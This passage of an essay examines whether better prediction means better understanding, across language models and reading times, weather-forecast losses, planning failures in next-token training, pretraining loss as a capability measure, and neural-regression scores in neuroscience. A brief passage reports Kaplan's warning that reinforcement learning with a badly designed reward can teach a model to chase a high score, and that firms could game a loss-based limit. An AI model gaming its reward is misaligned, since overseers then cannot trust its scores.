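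Oh and Schuler used two sets of reading times. In one, 181 people read stories on a screen and pressed a key to see each new word. In the other, a camera tracked the eyes of ten people as they read newspaper editorials. For each model, Oh and Schuler fitted a regression that predicted reading times from surprisal and from simpler properties such as word length. They then measured how much worse the regression did without surprisal.

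Each gain in next-word accuracy worsened the fit to human reading times, in both model families and on both datasets. The larger models underestimated how long people spend on names. A reader slows down at an unfamiliar surname, but a network trained on thousands of documents containing that name may predict it easily.

In a follow-up the same year, Oh and Schuler examined how the fit to human reading times changes during training. They used the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies at many points in a training run of about 300 billion tokens. Most of the models fit reading times best after about two billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through. After that, the fit got worse even as the models kept getting better at predicting text. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, because the fit improves and then declines within the same network.

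Later work has narrowed the result. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) traced most of the decline to rare words, which large models predict much more accurately than people do. Wilcox and colleagues (2023) trained smaller models from scratch in 13 languages and found that models that predicted text better also matched readers' eye movements better in 11 of them, so the decline seems to occur only with a large model or a great deal of training text. Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg (2024) improved the fit by up to 89% just by making the models' probabilities less extreme.

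One reply is *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), by Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues. A transformer processes text in layers, and researchers normally use only the prediction from the last one. When they took predictions from earlier layers instead, large models fitted human reading as well as small ones or better. The large models therefore still formed humanlike expectations in their earlier layers, which later layers refined into more accurate predictions.

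These studies all measure human likeness, which is a poor stand-in for understanding. A physicist who reads "eigenvalue" without slowing down is less like the average reader, but understands the sentence no less well. The downturn matters more for people who use the models, because a psychologist who picks the most accurate language model as a theory of human reading will probably pick the wrong one.

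### Forecasts of weather that never happens

GraphCast's smooth forecasts, like the 10 mm of rain for each of two towns when only one can get 20 mm, follow from the score that its developers trained it on. Suppose the true rainfall Y has mean μ, given everything the forecaster knows. The expected squared error of forecasting a single number c is

E[(Y − c)²] = Var(Y) + (μ − c)²

The first term does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when c = μ, so the best forecast under this score is the average of the possible outcomes, even if that average could never happen. For example, if a storm might be in any of ten places, the average is drizzle over a wide area.

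Suppose a forecaster instead makes a realistic forecast by picking one of the possible outcomes at random, in proportion to its probability. The forecast and the weather then vary independently around the same mean, so the expected squared error is 2 Var(Y), twice that of forecasting the average. Meteorologists call this the double penalty because a forecast that puts a sharp storm in the wrong place is penalized both where it predicted rain and where the rain fell.

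The amount of smoothing is also predictable. If a forecaster can account for 64% of the variance in tomorrow's wind, the forecasts with the lowest squared error will have only √0.64 = 0.8 times the standard deviation of real winds. At longer ranges less of the weather is predictable, so the forecasts get smoother. Even a network that reached the lowest possible squared error would produce forecasts that vary less than real winds.

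Subich and colleagues showed in 2025 that how realistic a model's forecasts are depends heavily on the score used to train it. They fine-tuned GraphCast with a modified loss that penalises too little variation separately from misplaced variation. The finest detail the network reproduced realistically shrank from about 1,250 km to 160 km, and its forecasts of strong winds and tropical cyclones improved.

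Other developers built models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. GenCast, which Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2025), turns random noise step by step into one possible state of the weather. Different noise gives a different possible state. A collection of these forecasts beat the leading physics-based system on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, and the individual forecasts stayed sharp for 15 days.

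The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put a probabilistic network into daily use in July 2025. Its developers trained it on a version of the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term penalises forecasts that are far from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. Lower scores are better. Suppose town A gets either 0 or 20 mm with equal probability. A firm forecast of 10 mm always scores 10. The honest forecast, which gives 0 and 20 mm a probability of 1/2 each, now does better, with a score of 10 − 5 = 5.

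This score can still fail to penalize physical mistakes if developers apply it to each place separately. A model that tosses one coin for town A and another for town B gets the same 5 at each town, although a quarter of its forecasts put the storm in both. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet and colleagues (2025) trained a network only on place-by-place scores, but it still learned realistic patterns across places. The same few random numbers affect its forecast for the whole globe, which makes it hard for the network to forecast each place independently.

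People found a flaw in the proxy used to train the weather networks and largely repaired it. Realism conflicted with one measure of accuracy, and the conflict mostly went away when developers chose a measure that rewards correct probabilities. (Language models already train on such a measure, log loss.) Physical realism is closer to understanding than human likeness is, since a forecast that breaks the laws of physics shows that the network has not fully learned them. But a network can produce realistic weather for the present climate without being able to predict what would happen if the oceans were five degrees warmer.

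### A shortcut that leaves nothing to learn from

A network trained on log loss can fail to learn the right answer, even though log loss rewards it. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a very simple planning task on which this training fails. Several paths lead away from a central point and never meet. The network receives the starting point, the end of one path and a shuffled list of all the connections, and has to write out the path between the two points.

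A person would trace the connections from the goal back to the centre to find which path to take. That is the only decision, because after the first step there is just one way to go.

During training, the network predicts each point after seeing the correct points before it. It soon learns that, at every step but the first, it can simply find the current point in the list and write down the point it leads to. Those steps then have almost no error left to learn from. The network has to learn the first step from the error on that step alone, without having practised the tracing that would solve it. In the experiments, transformers and Mamba, a newer type of network, both ended up choosing a path at random.

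Suppose there are five paths of five steps each. A network that guesses the first step and follows the list afterwards gets an average of 4.2 of the 5 steps (84%) right during training, but finds the whole path only 20% of the time. With paths of 50 steps, it gets 98.4% of the steps right and still finds the whole path only 20% of the time.

The failure does raise the loss, but only slightly. Guessing among five paths adds ln 5 ≈ 1.61 to the log loss, which is 0.32 per step on the short paths and 0.03 on the long ones. A network that could plan would have zero loss, so the proxy and the goal have the same optimum here, but training gets stuck before reaching it. The detective novel has the same structure, with one hard word among 100,000 easier ones.

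Small changes to the training remove the obstacle. Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks easily learned to give the path in reverse, starting from the goal, because every step then follows the list. Training the network to predict the whole path without seeing the correct earlier points also worked in some settings. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) showed that ordinary next-token training can succeed too if the network sees the same graph with several different goals.

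The task measures problem solving, and failing it is fairly good evidence that a network does not understand this kind of graph. Failure is weaker evidence about large language models, because a model that can write out its working before answering can trace the path backwards first, and the experiment does not prevent that.

### Training for longer and adapting less well

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of longer pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They compared two copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. The model kept improving with more pretraining. But after they fine-tuned both copies to follow instructions, the one with more pretraining did over 2% worse on several standard tests.

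"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" suggests that longer pretraining makes a model's weights more sensitive to change. In its experiments, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights harmed models more the longer they had been pretrained. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it can damage what the model learned earlier. Limiting these changes can delay the damage, but the model may then learn less of the new task.

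Performance after adaptation rises with more pretraining, then falls. The experiment isolates the cause better than most because the copies of the model differ mainly in how long they trained. It also covers an extreme case, since the copies trained on more than 2,000 tokens per weight, and a common rule for using computing power efficiently is about 20.

This result is more a reason for developers to be careful than evidence that better predictors understand less. Adaptability does resemble understanding, since someone who understands a subject can apply it to new questions. But fine-tuning changes the network itself, and a model may have an ability beforehand even if the change easily damages it. Similarly, a surgeon who forgets anatomy after a concussion may still have known it before.

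### OpenAI's record of falling loss

The best evidence on the other side comes from the largest models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, reports how well OpenAI's models predicted held-out text after pretraining. Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies use this score to set shared safety limits. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he takes much the same view of compression as his predecessor, Sutskever. He describes most methods in modern AI as ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

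The published measure is log-perplexity, which is log loss averaged over tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well the two still correlate.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. The trend changed in February 2026, after which the loss fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the old rate, the drop from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would have taken six and a half years. That drop means that the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 40% to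 47%.

There are reasons to be cautious about the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small, and that the figures may not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. If each token covers more text, it is harder to predict, so the chart could hide a real improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the break came when OpenAI fixed a two-year failure to scale up pretraining and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In that case, the improvement in prediction would be real, but the new pace would be a poor guide to the future.

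### Whether ability followed

Testing Goodhart's law with Pachocki's record also requires a measure of something people want from the models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published one alongside his company's losses in December 2026. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) report the figures. Each company measured loss on its own data, so losses can be compared only within a company.

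| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
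| Anthropic | Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The models with the lowest loss are also the most capable, and neither company's curve has flattened or turned down. From Fable 5 to the internal model of November, Anthropic's loss fell by 0.025 and capability rose by 16.4 points, or about two-thirds of a point for each thousandth of loss. The rise was not perfectly steady, since an internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5, released in September, but also a lower capability score (175.8 against 177.4).

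The table also shows ability rising with almost no change in prediction. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for results such as correct answers. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect that stage.

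Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o helps to separate the two causes, because neither had the training in long reasoning that distinguishes o1 and o3. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored ten points higher. This is probably the table's best evidence of what better prediction adds by itself, although GPT-4.5 was also a later model and its other training may have been better.

METR found that its capability index had not sped up in proportion to the faster fall in loss, 机器之心 reports. OpenAI's scores rose by 22 points in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, when loss hardly moved, and by 27 points in the nineteen months between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, when loss fell sharply. Two intervals are weak evidence, and a point may not represent the same amount of ability at every level of the index. But someone who tracked only loss would have missed one of the fastest periods of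 progress, between GPT-4o and o3.

Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found a similar pattern across four measures. Three of them, including one for mathematics, began to rise faster around the time companies introduced reasoning models. The fourth, which tests models on unusual machine learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, did not rise faster. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

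### How much of the gain goes with prediction

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimates the share of capability gains that comes from outside pretraining. He took 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He used log-perplexity to measure how well the underlying pretrained models predicted new text, then fitted a linear equation for capability based on log-perplexity and release date. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in capability.

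Among models with the same log-perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress would have happened without any improvement in prediction. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 35% to 75%. The result hardly changed when Ivanov tested the models on web text and miscellaneous data as well as code. This partly answers the criticism that OpenAI's chart makes newer models look better than they are because their training contained more code.

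The other half need not come from better prediction. Companies that improved their pretraining may also have improved their reinforcement learning in the same months, by more than their release dates account for. A cleaner experiment would apply identical reinforcement learning to pretrained models with different losses and compare the results. Ivanov is unsure that his estimate applies to the leading closed models.

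### A theorem as evidence

An open problem in mathematics is a harder test of problem solving than a benchmark, because nobody can leak its answer. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem on 8 September 2026. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. gw guesses from OpenAI's chart that the agents ran on GPT-6.2 Astra or on an internal model with the same pretraining, either of which would have been one of the company's best predictors.

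This is strong evidence that as predictors improve, they still get better at other things too. A proof checker rejects text that merely looks like mathematics, and Hills expects someone who understands to be able to draw a correct conclusion in a new case. The system as a whole seems to have some grasp of fluid equations.

The result is much weaker evidence that prediction produced the understanding. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics especially well, since a computer can check the answers and reward the correct ones. The number of agents also matters. If 10,000 agents worked independently and each had a one in 1,000 chance of finding a proof, at least one would almost certainly succeed, though any particular agent would nearly always fail. The method's origin is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with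 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

### What a limit on prediction would do

Pachocki's proposal would use loss as a means of control rather than a measurement, as the Bank of England did with its money equation. Kaplan finds loss useful in research for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it. A limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. It would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score for its own sake.

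Kaplan also applies Goodhart's law directly. Under a limit, companies would gain from making their loss look worse. 机器之心 lists some ways he thinks they could do this, such as changing how the size of the training steps shrinks towards the end of pretraining. A company would give up almost nothing by doing so, because customers don't pay for a low loss. To make a model look worse on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

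In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never outputs the letter Z could be arbitrarily capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that eventually appears in the text.

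## Whether models that predict brain activity explain the brain

For years, neuroscientists have recorded how neurons respond to pictures or sounds and scored artificial networks on how well their internal activity predicts those responses, favouring the networks with the highest scores. Critics have invoked Goodhart's law by name against this practice. The dispute is about whether neuroscientists with an accurate model have learned how the brain works, not whether the network itself understands the brain. The answer depends partly on whether the network works in a similar way to the brain.

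### How researchers score a network against neurons

Researchers call the method neural regression. They show the same images to a monkey and to a network. For each image, the network's units (its artificial neurons) produce a list of activity values, **x**. A regression then finds the weights that best turn this list into the response of a recorded neuron n:

predicted response of neuron n = **w**ₙ · **x** + bₙ

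The regression can use any weighted mixture of the network's units to predict each neuron's response, because no unit corresponds to a particular neuron. Researchers fit the weights on some of the images, predict the responses to the rest, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

Brain-Score, which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies this method to many networks and publishes a ranking. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes one of its datasets, which contains responses to 3,200 images of objects from 168 recording sites in a macaque's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, an area that primates use to recognise objects. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) describes the standard procedure, in which the regression first compresses the network's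 activity into 25 components, and researchers score the regression by cross-validation, with the images divided into ten parts.

Even a perfect model cannot reach a correlation of 1, because a neuron responds slightly differently each time it meets the same image. Researchers estimate the highest possible score, the noise ceiling, by splitting the repeated presentations into two halves and correlating them. Suppose the halves correlate at r = 0.6. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of all the presentations together:

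2r / (1 + r) = 0.75

A perfect model would then have a correlation of √0.75 ≈ 0.87 with the recordings, so a model with a correlation of 0.6 reaches 69% of the maximum. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) warns that a score without a ceiling confounds the quality of the model with the reliability of the data.

### The networks that were supposed to grow grid cells

*Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About the Brain?* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2024) argues that neuroscientists never agreed on what makes a model of the brain good, adopted the regression score as a proxy, and "then overfit to this proxy". The paper calls this an instance of Goodhart's law. It begins with a case in which the best-fitting models did not match key properties of the circuit they were supposed to explain.

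The circuit is in the medial entorhinal cortex, a part of the brain's navigation system that contains grid cells. As a mouse explores a room, each grid cell fires at many spots that form a regular triangular pattern. In rodents, the cells belong to an estimated four to eight groups, called modules, each with its own spacing between spots.

Several teams had reported that neural networks develop grid cells when trained on path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. In 2021 Aran Nayebi and his colleagues used such networks to predict recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex. The predictions were accurate, and the team concluded that the networks were excellent models of the area.

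*Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) summarises experiments in which Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration. Most learned the task, but few developed anything like grid cells. Triangular patterns appeared only when the networks had to reproduce the activity of simulated cells, each with a peak at one place and a dip around it, instead of giving coordinates. This training target didn't improve path integration, and it produced only one spacing, which the researchers set by choosing the width of the peak. In the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Rylan Schaeffer says that the researchers "needed to bake in those results".

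The scientists behind the original theory replied that simpler targets, without the dip, can also produce regular patterns under some settings. Schaeffer and colleagues found that those settings included randomly switching off half of the relevant units during training. When they switched off fewer units, the patterns disappeared but path integration did not get worse. The two sides still disagree about how natural the grids are, but even the original theory derives them from the shape of the target.

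The regression score did not reflect any of this. Researchers could see that the networks lacked proper modules because they already knew what grid cells look like. In a less familiar part of the brain, they might have had little besides the score to judge the networks by.

### What linear regression rewards

If the networks resembled the circuit so poorly, why did they predict its neurons so well? Schaeffer and colleagues answer that the scores mostly reflect the biases of linear regression, which does better when it has a richer set of inputs to combine. One measure of richness is effective dimensionality:

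D = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Each λᵢ is the variance of the network's activity along one of its principal components, the independent directions in which activity varies. If 100 directions have equal variance, D is 100. If one direction has 90% of the variance and the other 99 share the rest, D is about 1.2.

Three research groups studied navigation in mice, vision in macaques and hearing in humans. They found that regression scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of dimensions in a network's activity. Going from 10 dimensions to 20 therefore raises the score about as much as going from 100 to 200. A network could rank higher by having more varied activity, whether or not it works like the brain.

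There are two good replies. Brains may have high-dimensional activity themselves, in which case networks that share this property do resemble them more. Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner, who found the pattern in macaques, describe high dimensionality as a benefit to models of visual cortex. Dimensionality is also not the only thing that matters. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) breaks the prediction error into a sum over the network's principal components:

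error = Σ Wᵢ Eᵢ

Eᵢ depends on the network's variances and the number of training images. Wᵢ is the share of the neurons' variance that lies along component i, so it depends on how the network's activity relates to the brain's. A network with rich activity in the wrong directions will still score badly. But a network can share the directions along which the neurons vary even if it produces its activity by a completely different process from the brain's.

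*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), from the Brain-Score group, found no significant correlation between IT scores and the number of features in a network's layer. This is weaker counter-evidence than it seems, because a layer with 100,000 features can have a low effective dimensionality if its features all rise and fall together.

The scores also separate networks poorly. In *System identification of neural systems* (2023), networks with very different designs had nearly the same scores, with a standard deviation below 0.03. The same researchers tested whether the method could identify the correct network when it was among the candidates, and Schaeffer and colleagues describe the results as poor. However, for V1, the first area of visual cortex, the networks that clearly scored highest were designed with properties that experiments had found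 there, so a high score can reflect real biological knowledge.

*Traversing the solution space* tested how far a network's score can move when its weights are changed only in ways that leave its outputs fixed. These changes could move the score of the top network on the neural leaderboard from 0.618 to 0.719. That range of 0.101 is wider than the gap of 0.075 between the best and worst trained networks in the comparison.

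Brain-Score is supposed to measure internal activity, so a network's score should change when that activity changes. But people also use the ranking to decide which designs and training goals make networks more brainlike. If a network can move that far in the ranking without any change in what it does, a small lead over another network is weak evidence that its design is more brainlike.

### Whether Goodhart's law is the right diagnosis

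If linear regression has always favoured high-dimensional networks, the score was flawed before anyone optimised it. The complaint would then be an example of the view that prediction and understanding are different goals, and new recordings would not fix the flaw. Goodhart's law fits better if the score was once a good guide and became a worse one as people optimised it.

The score was probably a useful guide at first. Early studies found that networks trained to recognise objects predicted visual cortex better than models that scientists had designed by hand, so researchers knew which kind of model to pursue. In the 2019 paper, networks with higher IT scores also did better on benchmarks of primate behaviour, with a correlation of 0.87. Once most of the candidates were trained networks with similar scores, the remaining differences may have reflected dimensionality more than biological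 resemblance. This would be the extremal mechanism, in which a proxy works over a wide range but fails near the top. Nobody has tracked the link between score and biological resemblance closely enough over the years to confirm this.

### Swapping the backgrounds

In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) asked which parts of an image the predictions depend on. They used the 3,200 images from the IT dataset, which show objects from eight categories on random backgrounds. The images are meant to test object recognition, so the background should hardly matter.

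Researchers fitted the usual regression, then tested four networks on 168 pairs of images. In the control condition, each network received the image that the monkey had seen. In the swap condition, it received the same object from the same viewpoint on a different background, and the share of the neurons' variance that the networks explained fell by more than half.

This is strong evidence that the score does not measure how well a network models object recognition, but weaker evidence that the networks differ from IT cortex. If the neurons had ignored the background, their responses would have been much the same on either one, and swapping it should not have reduced the networks' accuracy much. The large drop suggests that the neurons also respond to backgrounds, or to how an object stands out against one, and that the networks captured some of this.

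Malhotra and Bowers object more broadly that a network can predict neural activity from features that merely accompany the ones the neurons respond to. Networks often recognise objects by texture, while people recognise them by shape. Since a cat's texture usually comes with a cat's shape, the network's representation of texture could predict the brain's representation of shape. In principle, two systems that represent entirely different features could predict each other perfectly if those features always occurred together.

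Language offers a similar case. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) describes an *eLife* study that compared sentences such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". When meaning depended on word order, language models organised it quite differently from human brains. In ordinary stories the words usually reveal who did what, whatever their order, so a model could predict brain responses to a story fairly well despite this difference.

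### Noise that scores like a brain

The background experiment examined networks that researchers had trained for other purposes. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, instead optimised the similarity scores directly. They started with a table of random numbers the same size as a set of neural recordings, and adjusted the numbers step by step to make them more similar to the recordings. They did this for several similarity measures, including linear regression.

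In two of their five datasets, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion. The researchers checked whether a simple classifier could tell from the optimised numbers which one the monkey was attending to. For one of these datasets, some measures gave scores near the maximum of 1 even though the numbers carried less of this information than the real neurons did. This happened with linear regression without held-out data, and with some versions that used held-out data and penalised large weights.

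No fixed score counted as good, either. In the other dataset, the score at which the numbers contained most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure.

The mathematics explains part of this. Suppose we take the neural recordings and replace one principal component, k, with random noise of the same variance. Cloos and colleagues derived how similar the altered data remain to the original under two of the measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA) and normalised Bures similarity (NBS):

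CKA ≈ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ² / Σ λᵢ²

NBS ≈ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ / Σ λᵢ

CKA squares the variances, so it largely ignores small components. A third measure, angular Procrustes, applies an arccosine to NBS, which makes it more sensitive to small losses. If the recordings have two components with 90% and 10% of the variance, and we destroy the smaller one, the scores are:

| Measure | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
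| CKA | 0.99 |
| NBS | 0.90 |
| Angular Procrustes | 0.71 |

If the smaller component encoded what the monkey was attending to, CKA would show an almost perfect match with data that had completely lost that information.

These optimised numbers are not a model, since they cannot respond to a new image. A network that has learned to recognise objects must contain information about objects, whatever its score. The experiment therefore shows that a high score does not guarantee the right information, but not that the networks on the leaderboard lack it. The optimised numbers sometimes contained the task information in a clearer form than the neurons did. The experiment matters more for newer models trained directly on brain recordings, because that training optimises something close to the score.

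### Better classifiers and worse models of visual cortex

*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), by Drew Linsley and colleagues, reports that as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, they became progressively worse at predicting the activity of neurons in macaque IT cortex. Linsley and colleagues tested 135 networks against recordings from two parts of IT, using the Brain-Score method, which fits every layer of a network and keeps the best. For years, researchers had been able to hope that better object recognition alone would make networks better models of vision.

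Linsley and colleagues partly fixed the problem with extra training that aligned the networks' representations of objects with those of humans. This suggests that the most accurate networks had come to rely on visual features that primates don't use. Similarly, the language models that predict text best are not the ones that best predict people's reading times.

Critics of neural regression should be careful with this result, because in it the regression score is the goal and accuracy on ImageNet is the proxy. A falling score shows that accuracy on ImageNet has become a poor guide to how brainlike a network is only if the score is trustworthy. Someone who thinks the score mostly reflects the biases of linear regression has little reason to be troubled when it falls, because the fall would not show whether the networks have become less brainlike.

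### Predicting neurons and controlling them

A model that explains what makes a neuron fire should also help researchers make it fire. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to design images for particular neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area. The chosen neurons fired more strongly when monkeys saw these images than when they saw natural images. This is better evidence than a regression score, because the researchers intervened on what the monkeys saw and used the network to choose the intervention.

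But in 2026 Wang and colleagues reported models that predict neurons well yet fail to control them. Goodhart's law offers one possible reason. To drive a neuron, a researcher searches a huge number of possible images for the one with the highest predicted response. That search favours images for which the model overestimates the response, just as picking the top scorer favours lucky candidates. The winning image may also look like nothing in the data used to fit the regression. A model can therefore make small errors on ordinary photographs and very large ones on the images the search finds.

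Controlling a neuron's activity with a model is also limited evidence that the model explains the brain. A researcher can use a network to find a strange image that excites a neuron without learning what the neuron contributes to vision. Success shows that the model has captured how the neuron's response depends on the image, but not that the brain calculates the response in the same way.

### What a predictive model helped to discover

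The best argument for prediction-led neuroscience is that it has produced findings that people can understand. In 2025 Andreas Tolias of Stanford and colleagues presented a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex. Weiler explains in *Building AI simulations of the human brain* that they trained a network on brain activity recorded while mice watched action movies, and that it could then predict how the neurons would respond to new visual inputs.

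The team used the twin to study which neurons connect to each other. Scientists already knew that similar neurons tend to connect, but neurons can be similar in what they respond to or in which part of the visual field they cover. According to SynBioBeta's *Digital Twins of Mouse Brains Could Rewrite Neuroscience*, what they respond to matters more. Two neurons that both respond to blue are more likely to connect than two that cover the same part of the visual field.

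The twin was useful because researchers could test it with as many images as they liked, whereas a mouse will watch a screen for only a limited time. They also needed an anatomical map of the actual connections, which accurate prediction could not have given them. Chirimuuta's concern about models that scientists cannot follow applies to the twin but not to the rule they found with it, which can be stated in one sentence.

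This kind of discovery does not require the network to work like a mouse's brain. The twin served as a measuring instrument, and its predictions only had to be accurate for the stimuli in question. Critics of neural regression can accept this, because they object to treating a high score as evidence that the network explains the brain. The discovery is a good reason to build accurate models, but not to rank theories of the brain by how accurately they predict its activity.

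### The bet on larger models of the brain

Several teams are now spending tens of millions of dollars on foundation models of the brain, large networks trained on vast amounts of neural data. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford and Neuralink were among those that released or began building one this year. The teams are betting that these models will keep improving with more data, as language models did.

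In an exchange published in *The Journal of Neuroscience* on 11 November 2026, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault disagreed about whether a model's success at predicting brain activity will help scientists explain the brain, and whether such an explanation has to include the body. They planned to continue the discussion four days later at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting in Washington.

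To explain the brain, advocates mostly expect to use the models as substitutes for it in experiments. *BrainWideBench*, a benchmark for predicting neural activity across many brain regions, presents prediction as a way to build surrogates on which scientists can test hypotheses about circuits. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) describes a model that predicts human brain responses to almost any sight or sound. Meta expects researchers to use it to test theories without needing human subjects.

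Testing stimuli on a model first could save a great deal of time. A laboratory might try 10,000 stimuli on the model and show volunteers only the ten most informative. But the volunteers are still necessary. If a model has learned to predict responses to objects partly from their backgrounds, an experiment on the model will reproduce that dependence, and the researcher may mistake it for a fact about object recognition. The risk is greatest with new kinds of stimuli, where a substitute for volunteers would also be most useful.

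Others doubt that scientists can extract simple principles from such large models. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described a nerve cell's electrical spike with equations in four variables. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* points out that these equations predicted the spike's shape and explained it by the flow of sodium into the cell and potassium out, and argues that AI is separating prediction from explanation. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* raises the possibility that no comparably short description exists for what the new models learn. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, also hold that predictive success does not guarantee understanding.

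An accurate model is still much easier to study than a brain. Researchers can read every unit, remove any connection and repeat an experiment exactly. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, recommends treating AI models as biologists treat fruit flies, as systems to perturb and modify, not as finished explanations of the brain. For example, "brain-tuning" brings a language model's internal representations closer to recorded brain activity, and researchers can then study what changed in the model. The approach fits the evidence well, because a model can differ from the brain and still teach us about it, just as fruit flies differ from humans and still teach us about genetics. But researchers have to check which findings carry over to the brain, as they do with findings from fruit flies.

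One reason to model the body as well as the brain is that brains evolved to control bodies. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that the body shapes brain function so deeply that models should include it. Pereira's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Start Loving NeuroAI* proposes modelling neural circuits, the body, physics and behaviour together, then using the model to predict the effects of a perturbation. Experiments would test those predictions, and the results would improve the model.

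A model needn't include a body to predict recorded brain activity, since the recordings already reflect the body's influence. It may need one to predict what happens when conditions change. The same command from the brain that lifts an empty hand will barely move a hand holding a heavy weight, and the signals returning to the brain will differ. A network trained only on recordings made with the hand empty could predict those recordings perfectly and still have no way to predict how the weight would change the signals.

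## Whether a better test of understanding would escape the problem

Harder tests of understanding also produce scores that developers can optimise for. If high accuracy on familiar data is weak evidence of understanding, the natural remedy is to test a system on unfamiliar data. For example, a researcher could take a network trained only on empty-handed movements and compare its predictions with new recordings of movements made with a weight in the hand. Researchers have also tested whether systems can explain their answers and apply concepts they can define, and have proposed asking them why and what-if questions about scientific theories.

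### Predicting what an intervention will do

Let P(Y | X = x) be the probability of Y when we observe that X equals x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) its probability when someone sets X to x from outside. In the barometer example, suppose that storms follow 10% of all days, but 80% of days on which the reading falls sharply. Then

P(storm | reading falls) = 0.8

P(storm | do(reading falls)) = 0.1

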